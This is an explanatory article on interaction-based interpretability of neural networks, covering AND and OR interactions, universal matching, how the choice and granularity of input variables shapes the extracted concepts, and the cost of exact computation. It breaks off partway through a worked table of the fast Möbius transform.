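# Choosing input variables and granularity when extracting interaction-based concepts from neural networks

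## Interactions as concepts, and the input variables they are built from

Interaction-based explanation is an interpretability method that expresses a neural network's output on one input as a sum of numerical effects, each belonging to a set of parts of that input. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", for example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" may together push a sentiment classifier's score towards "calm down", although none of them does so alone. Researchers who use this method call the sets with large effects the network's concepts.

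Before computing an effect, researchers have to decide what counts as one part of the input. In an image, a part could be a pixel, a square patch or a whole feature such as a nose. In a sentence, it could be a token (the fragment of text that a language model processes as one item), a word or a phrase. Different choices can lead to different concepts from the same network on the same input.

Much other interpretability work looks for meaning in single neurons or in circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons that do one job. As Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) stress in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, interactions are instead properties of the network as a whole. A researcher can compute interactions just by changing the input and recording the output.

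### Probing a model by masking

The researcher divides the input into n input variables. Each variable either keeps its original value or is masked, which means replacing that value with a baseline that should carry no information. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) used a variable's average over the dataset as the baseline for tables and photographs, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for clouds of 3D points. In language models, Zhang and colleagues mask a word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with a fixed neutral one. Anything the researcher leaves out of the analysis keeps its original value in every masked version and forms the fixed background.

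N is the set of all input variables, and S is any subset of it. v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S keep their values and all the others are set to their baselines. This output has to be a single number. For a classifier, researchers usually use the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class; for a language model, p is the probability of a chosen next token. An input with n variables has 2ⁿ masked versions, from the fully masked input, with output v(∅), to the original input, with output v(N).

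Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, consider the phrase "raining cats and dogs". We can split it into tokens and use 1 = "rain", 2 = "-ing", 3 = "cats" and 4 = "dogs" as the input variables, with "and" as fixed background. Suppose a classifier outputs the log odds that the phrase describes heavy rain. The outputs below are invented.

| Variables kept | v | Variables kept | v |
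| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | {2,3} | −0.9 |
| {1} | 0.2 | {2,4} | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | {3,4} | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | {1,2,3} | 0.9 |
| {4} | 0 | {1,2,4} | 0.8 |
| {1,2} | 0.8 | {1,3,4} | 1.2 |
| {1,3} | 1.2 | {2,3,4} | −0.9 |
| {1,4} | 0.2 | {1,2,3,4} | 1.7 |

### The AND interaction

With "rain" and "-ing" both in place, the output is 0.8. "Rain" alone gives 0.2 and "-ing" alone gives 0, so 0.6 of the output appears only when both are there. This remainder is the AND interaction of the pair, I({1,2}) = 0.6. For a larger set the rule is the same: take v(S) and subtract the interactions of every smaller set inside S, including the empty set, whose interaction is simply v(∅). Written out in terms of model outputs, the result is

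I(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L),

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The signs alternate with the size of L, so that the formula removes everything the smaller sets already explain, without removing anything twice.

For "rain", "-ing" and "cats" the formula has eight terms:

I({1,2,3}) = v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) − v(∅)
= 0.9 − 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0.

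The three tokens together do produce an output of 0.9, but smaller sets account for all of it. Repeating the calculation for all sixteen subsets leaves five non-zero effects:

- I({1}) = 0.2 ("rain")
- I({1,2}) = 0.6 ("rain", "-ing")
- I({1,3}) = 1.0 ("rain", "cats")
- I({2,3}) = −0.9 ("-ing", "cats")
- I({1,2,3,4}) = 0.8 (all four)

They add up to 1.7, the output on the whole phrase. The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it, so the list has one interaction of order 1, three of order 2 and one of order 4.

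The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where the variables are players, a set of players is a coalition, and v(S) is what the coalition can earn by itself. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces I(S) to John Harsanyi, who introduced it in 1959 as the dividend of a coalition (interpretability papers usually cite his 1963 article). Harsanyi built on the work of Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1953 that one can write any game, in exactly one way, as a weighted sum of games that each pay 1 if all the members of some coalition T are present and 0 otherwise. The weights are the dividends, which mathematicians also call Möbius coefficients. In a game, a coalition with no players earns nothing by convention, but a network still has an output when every variable is masked, and this output becomes I(∅).

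The Shapley value, which is more familiar in machine learning, gives each variable a single importance score. It is calculated by splitting each dividend equally among the variables in its set, then adding up each variable's shares. In the example, "-ing" receives 0.3 from its pair with "rain", −0.45 from its pair with "cats" and 0.2 from the set of all four, for a total of 0.05. With a score this low, the token looks almost irrelevant, although it takes part in two strong effects of opposite sign.

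Ren, Li and colleagues used the dividend to define a neural network's concepts in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2023). One of their tests used functions with known answers, such as y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where each variable is 0 or 1 and the true interactions are the three products. They took as many top-ranked interactions as there were true ones and measured the overlap between the two lists on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 1.00 for the functions themselves, and 0.97 and 0.98 for two networks trained to imitate similar functions. The method can therefore recover the right sets of variables, but in this test the right variables were already given by the functions.

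### Universal matching

Ren and colleagues also showed that the AND interactions reproduce the model's output on every masked version of the input, and not only on the original. For any set T of kept variables,

v(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} I(S).

The name for this property is universal matching. The proof, which Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, write out in full, takes a few lines. Put the definition of I(S) into the right-hand side and collect the terms that contain the same output v(L):

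Σ_{S ⊆ T} I(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ T} v(L) · Σ_{S: L ⊆ S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|S|−|L|).

If L = T, the inner sum has the single term 1. If L has k fewer variables than T, there are C(k,m) ways to add m of the missing variables to L, so the inner sum is Σ_m C(k,m)(−1)^m = (1 − 1)^k = 0. The outer sum therefore equals v(T).

In the example, masking "dogs" switches off the one interaction that contains it, and the remaining effects, 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 − 0.9, add up to the 0.9 in the table.

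The identity holds for any function of n on/off variables, including one that assigns a random number to every mask. A perfect match over all 2ⁿ masks is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything one would call a concept.

### OR interactions and the fitted split

Some parts of an input substitute for each other instead of combining. In their technical note Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the output is −1 when at least one of the two words remains and 0 when both are masked. AND interactions describe this clumsily, with −1 for "boring", −1 for "disappointing" and +1 for the pair to undo the double counting. An OR interaction is an effect that appears when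 at least one variable in its set remains, and a single OR interaction of −1 covers the whole case. For a non-empty set S, the formula is

I_or(S) = −Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N∖L),

where N∖L means all the variables except those in L.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) notes that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states exchanged. This gives a short proof that OR interactions also match every output. Define w(L) = v(N∖L), so that I_or(S) is the negative of the AND interaction of S computed on w. An OR effect is active under T when its set shares a variable with T, that is, when the set does not lie wholly inside N∖T. By the AND result, the active effects sum to −[w(N) − w(N∖T)] = v(T) − v(∅). The remaining constant v(∅) can be assigned to any term. Li and Zhang's note makes it the OR effect of the empty set,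 while *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) includes it in the AND part.

So either kind of interaction could explain the whole output by itself. In practice researchers mix them, because a mixture can be much shorter. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a function of five on/off variables that needs three AND interactions and one OR interaction, or else six AND interactions. To find a short mixture, one splits the output on every mask L into two parts,

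v_and(L) = ½v(L) + γ_L and v_or(L) = ½v(L) − γ_L,

and computes AND interactions from v_and and OR interactions from v_or. There is one adjustable number γ_L per mask. An optimiser then searches for the values that minimise the sum of the absolute sizes of all the interactions, a penalty of the Lasso type, which tends to drive small effects to zero. The two parts add up to v whatever the values of γ, so universal matching holds for every split. The penalty selects for brevity alone.

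Because network outputs are noisy, most implementations also let the explanation differ from each output by up to a small tolerance, which Li and Zhang's note sets at 5 per cent of the gap between v(N) and v(∅). An interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, and Chen and colleagues show that if each output carries independent random noise of variance σ², the interaction has variance 2ᵏσ². An order-10 interaction therefore has 512 times the variance of an order-1 interaction.

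The split is not unique. Chen and colleagues fitted it twice for one sentence and one network (BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify sentiment), starting from different γ values. The 100 largest interactions from each fit overlapped by only 21 per cent. The penalty is a convex function of γ, so any local minimum is also global. The two fits must therefore have been either tied solutions or searches that stopped early, although Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to separate local minima with similar losses. In either case, a reader who sees the results of only one fit cannot tell which interactions would appear again in a second. To address this, Chen and colleagues fit several networks together, with a penalty that favours interactions the networks share.

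In the "raining cats and dogs" example all the effects are AND effects, and v_or is zero for every mask.

### Why researchers call them concepts

An interaction counts as a concept if it is salient, meaning that its absolute effect exceeds a chosen threshold. Li and Zhang, in their study of symbolic concepts, set the threshold at 5 per cent of the largest effect in the input. In the example this is 0.05, so all five interactions with non-zero effects are salient. A threshold of 0.3 would remove only "rain".

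The word "concept" has a technical meaning here. Ren and colleagues note that earlier interpretability work used it differently, and Chen and colleagues concede that there is no accepted definition of a network's concepts, because nobody can write down what a human concept is. Li and Zhang themselves raise the objection that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the sum correct. Answering it requires facts about trained networks that the algebra does not guarantee.

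Few interactions are salient. Zhang and colleagues examined image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a classifier of 3D point clouds, using nine or ten input variables per input. Ten variables allow 2,048 AND and OR interactions, but the average number of salient ones per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. The 100 largest interactions, plus a constant, reproduced the outputs on all masks with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. The Lasso penalty favours short lists, which partly explains this result, but it cannot explain all of it, because no choice of split lets 100 effects reproduce 1,024 unrelated outputs that closely. Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of salient interactions, under conditions on how the average output grows as more variables remain unmasked. The number of strong effects also depends on how variables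 are masked. Ren and colleagues found that adjusting the baseline values within a narrow range around the average left fewer strong effects, and they regard the choice of the best baseline as an open problem.

Salient interactions also recur across inputs. For a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 interactions that were most often salient across 50 images. On average, this list contained 83.0 per cent of an image's salient interactions. For point clouds of motorbikes, the figure was 68.7 per cent. Both experiments had nine variables and about a thousand possible interactions, so a random list of 100 would have contained roughly a tenth of the salient ones.

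Different networks also agree to some extent. When Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks trained for the same task, between 50 and 95 per cent of the salient interactions in one were salient in the other, with higher overlap for the strongest effects. For random sets of the same size, the overlap was usually below 5 per cent. When they deliberately added wrong labels or heavy input noise to the training data, the interactions recurred less across inputs and their signs became less consistent. Universal matching holds equally well for networks trained on such data. The best answer to the objection is therefore that recurrence depends on what the network has learned, while universal matching does not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make interactions the only way to describe a network.

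Recurrence does depend on the variables. The same interaction can be identified in two photographs only if the variables mean the same thing in both. The eyeglasses experiment had such variables because people had marked nine facial parts by hand, such as the nose, the mouth and the left eye. If the variables had been squares of a fixed grid laid over loosely framed photographs, the same set of squares might have covered a mouth in one picture and a collar in the next.

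### What the definitions leave open

Every formula above takes N, the list of input variables, as given. Choosing N includes choosing the granularity of the analysis, or how finely to divide the input. With words instead of tokens as variables, the example would have three variables, "raining", "cats" and "dogs", and eight masked versions instead of sixteen. No mask would separate "rain" from "-ing", so the effect of 1.0 for "rain" with "cats" and the effect of −0.9 for "-ing" with "cats" could no longer appear as two concepts. The word-level interactions would still match the model's output exactly on all eight masks, as the token-level interactions do on all sixteen, so universal matching gives no reason to prefer one list to the other. Zheng and colleagues state that no theory determines whether the variables of an image should be pixels or regions, or whether those of a text should be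 words or tokens.

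## Choosing the units in images, text and other inputs

No theory determines what the input variables should be, so researchers choose them based on convention and available computation. They must decide how to divide the input into pieces and, because each added variable doubles the number of model runs, which pieces to analyse. Most of the studies described below analyse about ten pieces of each input and keep the rest as fixed background.

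To judge a unit, we need to know how to mask it and whether masking it alone changes the model's output. We also need to know who or what drew its boundaries, and whether we can find the same unit in another sample, which we must do to check whether a concept recurs.

A unit can be useful even if masking it alone does not change the output, as with "boring" and "disappointing" in the OR interaction of the film review. But if masking single units rarely changes the output on any input, the units are probably too small.

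### Pixels, patches and superpixels

The image file already defines the pixels, so using them as input variables takes no judgement. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 of them. To mask one, a researcher replaces its colour with an average colour. This rarely changes the output, because the neighbouring pixels have almost the same colour. Hiding an eye requires masking hundreds of pixels together, and even an interaction of order 100 is far too large for any method that tests every subset. The same pixel position also shows different things in different photographs, though less so in small, centred images such as handwritten digits, where the strokes fall in roughly the same places.

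Square patches are large enough that masking one can noticeably change the network's output. The researcher lays a grid over the image and masks a patch by filling it with the average colour. A grid is easy to make and keeps the researcher's expectations from shaping the units, but it ignores what is in the picture. One patch may contain half an eye and some cheek, while the other half of the eye is in the next patch. The filled patch is also a flat square with sharp edges, which seldom occurs in photographs, and the network may react to the square as well as to the missing content. The grid is less arbitrary for vision transformers, which are image models that start by cutting their input into patches. A typical one reads a 224 × 224 image as 196 patches, and a researcher can mask exactly those.

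A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An algorithm draws the boundaries, usually along visible edges, so a superpixel is more likely than a square to cover one whole object or part. The algorithm can still fail where colour boundaries don't match object boundaries, for example by splitting a striped shirt into stripes or merging a white dog with the snow. Masking also preserves the outline, so if the researcher fills a dog-shaped superpixel with grey, the network still receives the dog's silhouette. The number of superpixels also varies between images, and a superpixel in one image has no set counterpart in another.

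### Blocks of an early feature map

Researchers can mask values inside the network instead of painting over pixels. In a convolutional network, an older but still common type of image classifier, each layer produces a feature map, which is a grid with one number per channel at each position. Each number measures how strongly some pattern is present there. In the early layers the grid still lines up with the image, so a block of the map corresponds to a square of the photograph.

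Zhang and colleagues worked this way with four classifiers, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet, on a thousand ImageNet photographs. For VGG-16, they took an early map of 112 × 112 positions, trimmed one row or column from each edge and cut the rest into a 5 × 5 grid of blocks. For the ResNets, the map had 56 × 56 positions, and they trimmed three rows or columns from each edge before cutting the same grid. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, one block corresponds to a square about 44 pixels wide for VGG-16 and 40 for the ResNets. They kept the ten blocks with the highest average activation as input variables. They masked a block by replacing every value in it with a fixed baseline value for its channel.

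The other fifteen blocks kept their values in every masked version, so 60 per cent of the grid remains visible even in the "fully masked" input, and v(∅) is the model's output on a photograph with only the ten active blocks masked. If the network can recognise a dog from the other fifteen blocks, the interactions describe only what the ten active blocks add.

Masking a block also does not remove quite all of its information. At the VGG-16 layer that Zhang and colleagues used, each position responds to a window of 14 × 14 pixels, so the positions just outside a masked block still carry some information about roughly its outermost six pixels. This is tolerable for blocks 44 pixels wide, but with much smaller blocks the unmasked neighbours would reveal most of the content.

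In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a finer grid and chose the blocks at random. They divided an early feature map into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, discarded the outer ring and drew ten patches from the central 6 × 6. Their networks classified small images and photographs of birds. They had cropped the bird photographs to the bird, so the central patches usually showed part of it. They describe the masking baseline for images inconsistently, as the average colour of all pixels in a footnote to the main text but as zero on the feature map in the detailed settings. The feature map comes directly after a step that turns negative numbers into zeros, so a zero there means that the network found no trace of the pattern it was detecting.

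Selecting the most active blocks favours the busiest parts of the picture, which may not be the parts that decide the class, because early layers of image classifiers respond mainly to edges, colours and texture. A leafy hedge can push a plain white plate out of the top ten, and then no concept can include the plate. A random draw avoids this bias but is unlikely to include any particular combination of patches. When ten patches are drawn from 36, two given patches are both included in about 7 per cent of draws, and three given patches in fewer than 2 per cent.

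Whether that matters depends on the question. Cheng and colleagues studied how the total strength of interactions is spread over the orders, averaged over 50 test images per network, and random patches are a reasonable sample for that purpose. Random patches would be a poor choice for listing the concepts behind one classification.

Zhang and colleagues' bound on the number of salient interactions relies on the condition that the average output rises steadily and smoothly as more of the image becomes visible. To test this condition, they needed to cover the whole grid, which would have required over 33 million masked versions per image with 25 variables. They reduced the grid to thirteen variables by joining blocks into twelve pairs, based only on adjacency, and leaving one block single. As a result, they checked the condition for image classifiers on larger units than the ones from which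 they extracted interactions.

### Parts marked by people

Parts that people mark by hand keep their meaning from one sample to the next. In their eyeglasses experiment, Zhang and colleagues used nine parts in celebrity portraits from the public CelebA collection: the forehead, the two eyes, the nose, the two cheeks, the mouth, the chin and the hair. Masking a whole facial feature removes far more than masking a pixel, and the resulting concepts are easy to read.

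They are also easy to misread because the glasses are not among the nine parts. The frames and lenses lie across the eyes and nose, so an interaction between "left eye" and "right eye" may be due to the glasses and have little to do with the eyes. The background is not among the parts either, so an analysis using these units could not detect whether the network had learned to associate glasses with bookshelves.

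For 3D shapes, Zhang and colleagues started from the labels that come with ShapeNet, a public library of object models. Its motorbikes have six labelled parts: gas tank, seat, handle, light, wheel and frame. They split the wheel label into front and back wheel, and the frame into front, middle and back, which gave nine parts for each of 100 motorbikes. With a single "wheel" variable, both wheels are present or masked together, so an effect that needs both wheels can't be distinguished from an effect of one. They masked a part by moving its points to the centre of the object, which keeps the number of points the same.

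If nobody has labelled the parts, a clustering algorithm can group nearby points, but the groups are as hard to match between objects as superpixels are between photographs. Tables are the easiest case because a column such as age or income is already a variable with the same meaning in every row.

Marking parts by hand takes labour and assumes that the network divides the input as people do. A network may instead rely on a texture that runs across three parts, or on a small detail inside one. With hand-marked parts, the texture would appear as an interaction among the three parts, and the detail would be attributed to the whole part.

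### Tokens and words

A language model takes tokens as input, so tokens are the smallest units that a researcher can mask without looking inside the model. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, mostly according to how often strings of letters occur together. Common words usually form a single token, and rarer ones are split into several. If a tokeniser splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", for example, an analysis of tokens can show that the prefix reverses the effect of "happy", which an analysis of whole words cannot.

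Masking a piece of a word can also produce text that no one would write. In the "raining cats and dogs" example, which uses invented numbers, masking the token "rain" leaves "-ing" behind and lowers the output from 1.7 to −0.9, while masking the whole word "raining" lowers it only to 0. Real models have this problem too, because their training text rarely contains a bare suffix before "cats", and their output on such input may have little to do with how they handle ordinary text.

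Using words as variables avoids these fragments. It also makes it possible to compare models, because their tokenisers differ and a set of tokens in one may have no counterpart in another. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions shared by language models from several families, including Qwen, LLaMA and BERT. They used words as variables and masked all the tokens of a word together. For example, they report that "strong" and "spatial" interact and together add 0.87 to the score of "variation" as the next token. They also report an OR interaction in which either "fly" or "airspace" lowers the score of "rules" by 0.53.

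Lou and colleagues used ten input variables for each prompt. If a prompt had more than ten words, they excluded words with little meaning of their own, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, and drew ten at random from the rest. The excluded words stayed in the text as fixed background. Cheng and colleagues did much the same with movie reviews, drawing ten words at random after excluding punctuation, special characters and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of").

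The two studies masked words differently, partly because their models differ. Cheng and colleagues used a version of BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words. Its vocabulary includes a special token that stands for a hidden word, and they replaced each masked word with this token. Most language models that generate text have no such token, so Lou and colleagues replaced the embedding of every token in each masked word with a baseline embedding.

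Both methods keep the masked word's position in the sequence, because deleting the word would shift every later word and so change more than one variable. But the placeholders still carry a little information. A five-token phrase leaves five identical placeholders in a row, and a model could infer from them that something long is missing.

### Phrases, sentences and documents

Phrases are the natural choice for expressions whose meaning does not come from their separate words. They also let a researcher cover more text with the same number of variables. Zhang and colleagues picked ten words or phrases by hand from each of 100 sentences about topics such as monetary policy and public health, seeking ones with a meaning of their own. They masked all the tokens of a phrase together.

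Masking a phrase tends to change the output more than masking one of its words, and a phrase can have a counterpart in another text or even another language. But someone has to decide where each phrase begins and ends, and treating it as one variable hides the interactions between its words. If "not bad" is one variable, the analysis can show that the phrase makes a review positive, but not that "not" reverses "bad". Annotators may also choose different boundaries. If one marked "with an axe" as a phrase and another marked "chased Charlie with an axe", their lists of concepts would have few sets in common.

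Dividing text into sentences takes less judgement, because punctuation marks most of the boundaries. Masking a sentence removes a whole statement, which changes the output if the answer depends on that statement and no other sentence repeats it. But sentences depend on each other. If the first sentence introduces Andy and the second begins with "He", masking the first also removes the person the pronoun refers to, so the measured effect mixes the lost facts with the lost reference. The same sentence also rarely appears in more than one text, so at best a researcher can match sentences by role, such as the sentence in each court case that states the injury.

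Whole documents make sense as units when a model answers a question from several sources, such as search results. Their boundaries come with the data. An interaction between two documents is easy to interpret because it suggests that the model combined them, and two documents that contain the same fact should produce an OR interaction. However, a document can contain hundreds of statements, and a large effect for the whole document does not show which of them mattered.

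### Phrases chosen by experts: a study of legal judgments

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the most elaborate selection procedure for text in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, which examines whether language models reach legal judgments for the right reasons. They took 100 cases from each of several English and Chinese collections. Two senior legal experts, each with more than ten years in practice, chose ten informative phrases per case. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases into three classes. Relevant phrases directly support the judgment, irrelevant phrases do not, and forbidden phrases should play no part in it, typically because they describe someone else's actions. To limit disagreement, the researchers had the experts select simple cases on which countries' laws would not differ in subtle ways.

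In one case, Andy and Bob argue with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The ten input phrases are "morning", "had an argument", "chased", "with an axe", "bit", "slightly injured", "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death". Experts labelled the last four as forbidden for a judgment on Andy. SaulLM, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly gave "Assault" for Andy. "Slightly injured" contributed 0.47 to the score and "bit" 0.33, but "with a shovel" contributed 0.93 and "death" −1.04. An interaction counts as reliable if it matches the experts' labels. An AND interaction, for instance, must contain at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. By this measure, reliable interactions made up 41.5 per cent of the total interaction strength.

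Using phrases as variables let the researchers compare models across two languages, which tokens would not have allowed. The case was originally in Chinese, so they also tested it on BAI-Law, a Chinese legal model, with the same phrases. "Bit" and "slightly injured" supported the judgment in both models.

The selection of phrases also limits the conclusion. Chen, Huang and colleagues infer that the model memorised words such as weapons and did not work out who did what. But the names "Andy" and "Bob" are not among the ten phrases, so they stay in the text in every masked version and no interaction can link "Bob" to "with a shovel". The analysis therefore cannot show directly whether the model made that link, though the shovel's large effect on the judgment about Andy is a reason to suspect that it did not. Testing the explanation would require making the names variables too, perhaps in place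 of "morning" and "had an argument".

The 41.5 per cent share also depends on which phrases the experts picked. If a model knew nothing about law and its single-phrase effects were all equally strong, 40 per cent of that strength would count as reliable, because four of the ten phrases were relevant. For AND interactions between two phrases, the figure would be about 31 per cent, because 14 of the 45 possible pairs contain a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. SaulLM did little better than this imaginary model, which supports the researchers' worry. But SaulLM could have received quite a different score if there had been two forbidden phrases instead of four. In another of their cases, which involved a fight and had no forbidden phrases, it reached 76.9 per cent.

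A robbery case shows why it helps for experts to include phrases that should not matter. The victim's occupation was one of the ten variables, and "a judge" on its own added 0.19 to the score for "Robbery". When the researchers changed "a judge" to "a volunteer", the model no longer answered "Robbery". If the experts had picked only the facts of the crime, the occupation would have remained in the background and the interactions could not have revealed its influence.

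The same study also has examples with larger units. One case, about a fatal stabbing, has only five variables, one of which is the whole statement "Andy stabbed Bob with a knife." The actor and the act therefore always appear or disappear together. This keeps every masked version readable, but researchers can't test whether the model connects the two.

### What a selection rule can hide

A word that stays in the background cannot appear in any concept, however much the model depends on it. In their 2024 work on generalizable interactions, Chen and colleagues described the concept of heavy rain as the set of four words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs", and supposed that masking any one of them would remove the effect. With a rule that drops conjunctions, we could at best find "raining", "cats" and "dogs". The running example has the same limitation because "and" is fixed background there.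 The effect of 0.8 for all four tokens comes from inputs that all contain "and", so we cannot tell from the table whether "raining cats dogs" would still suggest heavy rain.

Leaving "and" out of the input variables loses little, but leaving out "not" can reverse an explanation. In the sentence "this movie is not bad", a model may treat "bad" as negative and the pair "not" and "bad" as positive. If "not" is fixed background, every masked version of the sentence contains it, so "bad" only ever appears as part of "not bad". The analysis may then list "bad" as a word that makes a review positive. The word does have that effect when "not" is present, but a reader who sees only the list would think it is positive on its own. Standard stopword lists usually include "not", so using them to filter movie reviews is risky.

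Lou and colleagues' rule drops articles, prepositions and conjunctions. This doesn't affect "not", but it removes "without", "but", "if" and "unless". Half of their prompts came from financial texts, where small words can determine the main point. For example, in "profit went from 5 to 3 million", only "from" and "to" show that profit fell. A safer rule would drop articles and keep any word that negates, contrasts, sets a condition or gives a direction.

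In their legal study, Chen and colleagues suggest using established attribution methods to find the words or phrases worth analysing. But these methods give each word a single score, so they can miss a word whose effects cancel. In the running example, keeping the three tokens with the highest Shapley values would drop "-ing" and lose both of its strong pair effects.

Choosing by hand avoids these mechanical errors, but the choice then reflects the researcher's expectations. Someone who picks ten phrases that seem important will mostly find concepts made of such phrases. The legal study partly guards against this by including phrases such as "morning" that should have no effect. Random selection is the best protection against this bias, but it will often miss the word that matters most to the sentence's meaning.

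The counts in the table are rough. For units that are usually numerous, they show how many an input contains and, where the studies above used a subset, how many were analysed.

| Unit | Typical count | Masking method | Main strength | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel | 50,176 in a 224 × 224 image | Average colour, or zero for digits | No judgement needed | One pixel hardly affects the output |
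| Square patch | 196 in a typical vision transformer | Average colour | Simple, and matches what a vision transformer reads | Cuts through objects; the filled square is itself unusual |
| Superpixel | Tens to hundreds | Average colour | Follows visible edges | The outline survives masking; no match between images |
| Feature-map block | 25 to 64, of which 10 analysed | Fixed value per channel, or zero | No painted squares in the photograph | Most of the image stays visible; content differs between images |
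| Annotated part of an image or 3D object | 9 | Baseline values; points moved to the object's centre | Same meaning in every sample | Labour; human categories may not fit the network |
| Token | Tens to thousands | Baseline embedding or mask token | Exactly what the model reads | Leaves word fragments; differs between models |
| Word | Tens to thousands, of which 10 analysed | All its tokens together | Comparable between models | Filters may drop "not", "but" or "without" |
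| Phrase | 10, or 4 to 5 if clause-sized | All its tokens together | Keeps expressions whole; can match across languages | Boundaries and selection depend on the annotator |
| Sentence | A few to dozens | All its tokens together | Punctuation gives the boundaries | Breaks references between sentences |
| Document | A few to dozens | All its tokens together | Shows whether a model combines sources | Hides which statement mattered |

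## The cost of testing every subset, and the effect of analysing only a few variables

Most studies analyse only about ten variables and leave the rest of the input unchanged because exact extraction takes so much computation. This choice changes the effects they measure and sometimes reverses their signs.

### Every subset needs its own model run

The interaction of all n variables, I(N), adds and subtracts the model's outputs on all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input, so computing it requires running the model on every one of them. Skipping even one run can leave several interactions unknown. Suppose we never test the input that keeps only "-ing" and "cats" in the "raining cats and dogs" example. Its output appears in the formula for every set that contains both tokens, so we cannot compute four of the sixteen interactions: the pair itself, the two sets of three that contain it, and the set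 of all four. The other fifteen outputs don't determine the missing one, because any value for it would give a valid list of interactions. Fewer runs are enough only if we assume something about the interactions in advance, for example that nearly all of them are zero, as sparse recovery algorithms do.

The times below assume a model that processes 1,000 masked inputs per second, a made-up rate chosen for convenience. The last column shows how many subtractions the fast method explained below needs to turn the model's outputs into interactions.

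| Variables | Example | Model runs | Time for the runs | Subtractions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Ten words of a prompt | 1,024 | 1 second | 5,120 |
| 13 | A 5 × 5 grid with its blocks paired | 8,192 | 8 seconds | 53,248 |
| 20 | The tokens of a short sentence | 1.05 million | 17 minutes | 10.5 million |
| 25 | A full 5 × 5 grid | 33.6 million | 9 hours | 419 million |
| 196 | A 14 × 14 grid of patches | About 10⁵⁹ | About 3 × 10⁴⁸ years | About 10⁶¹ |

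Going from 10 to 25 variables already requires far more masked inputs in practice. The image study by Zhang and colleagues used ten blocks per photograph and needed about 4.1 million masked inputs across all its photographs and classifiers. Using all 25 blocks as variables would require about eight times that number for a single photograph.

Computing interactions takes longer for language models. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked how interactions change while models of 3 to 8 billion parameters receive further training on examples of good answers. They report that computing all the interactions takes 30 to 50 seconds per input. If an input with ten variables takes 40 seconds and the time is proportional to the number of masks, an input with twenty variables would take more than eleven hours.

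Nearly all of the computation in a single extraction is spent running the model. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations for each token it reads, so 1,024 runs on a prompt of 100 tokens take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Turning the 1,024 outputs into interactions takes a few thousand operations.

The arithmetic matters more when researchers fit the split between AND and OR interactions, because the optimiser recomputes every interaction at every step. The model outputs do not change between steps, so researchers can run the model once per mask and store the results. The pseudocode in the fine-tuning study by Zhang and colleagues places the model call inside the optimisation loop, so copying it literally would needlessly repeat all 2ⁿ runs at each step.

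### The fast Möbius transform

The direct way to compute the interactions is to apply the formula to each set separately. The formula has 2ᵏ terms for a set of k variables, so covering every subset of n variables takes 3ⁿ terms, or about 3.5 billion for twenty variables. Most of this work is repeated, because the same differences between outputs appear in many of the sums.

The fast Möbius transform computes each difference once and reuses it. *Trimmed Moebius Inversion and Graphs of Bounded Degree* (Björklund, Husfeldt and colleagues, 2008) presents it as a special case of a general algorithm that Yates published in 1937. *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform* (Kennes and Smets, 2013), which dates from the early 1990s, develops it for a theory of evidence that assigns weights to sets of possibilities.

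The method starts with a table that holds the model's output for each subset. It then goes through the variables one at a time. For variable j, it takes the entry for each set that contains j and subtracts the entry for the same set without j. After one pass for each variable, the entry for every set S is I(S). Half of all sets contain any given variable, so each of the n passes takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions, for a total of n·2ⁿ⁻¹.

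Here is the method applied to the running example, where 1 = "rain", 2 = "-ing", 3 = "cats" and 4 = "dogs". The order of the passes doesn't change the final column, but this order is convenient because the column after the "cats" pass will be useful again below.

| Set | Output v | After "rain" | After "cats" | After "-ing" | After "dogs" = I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
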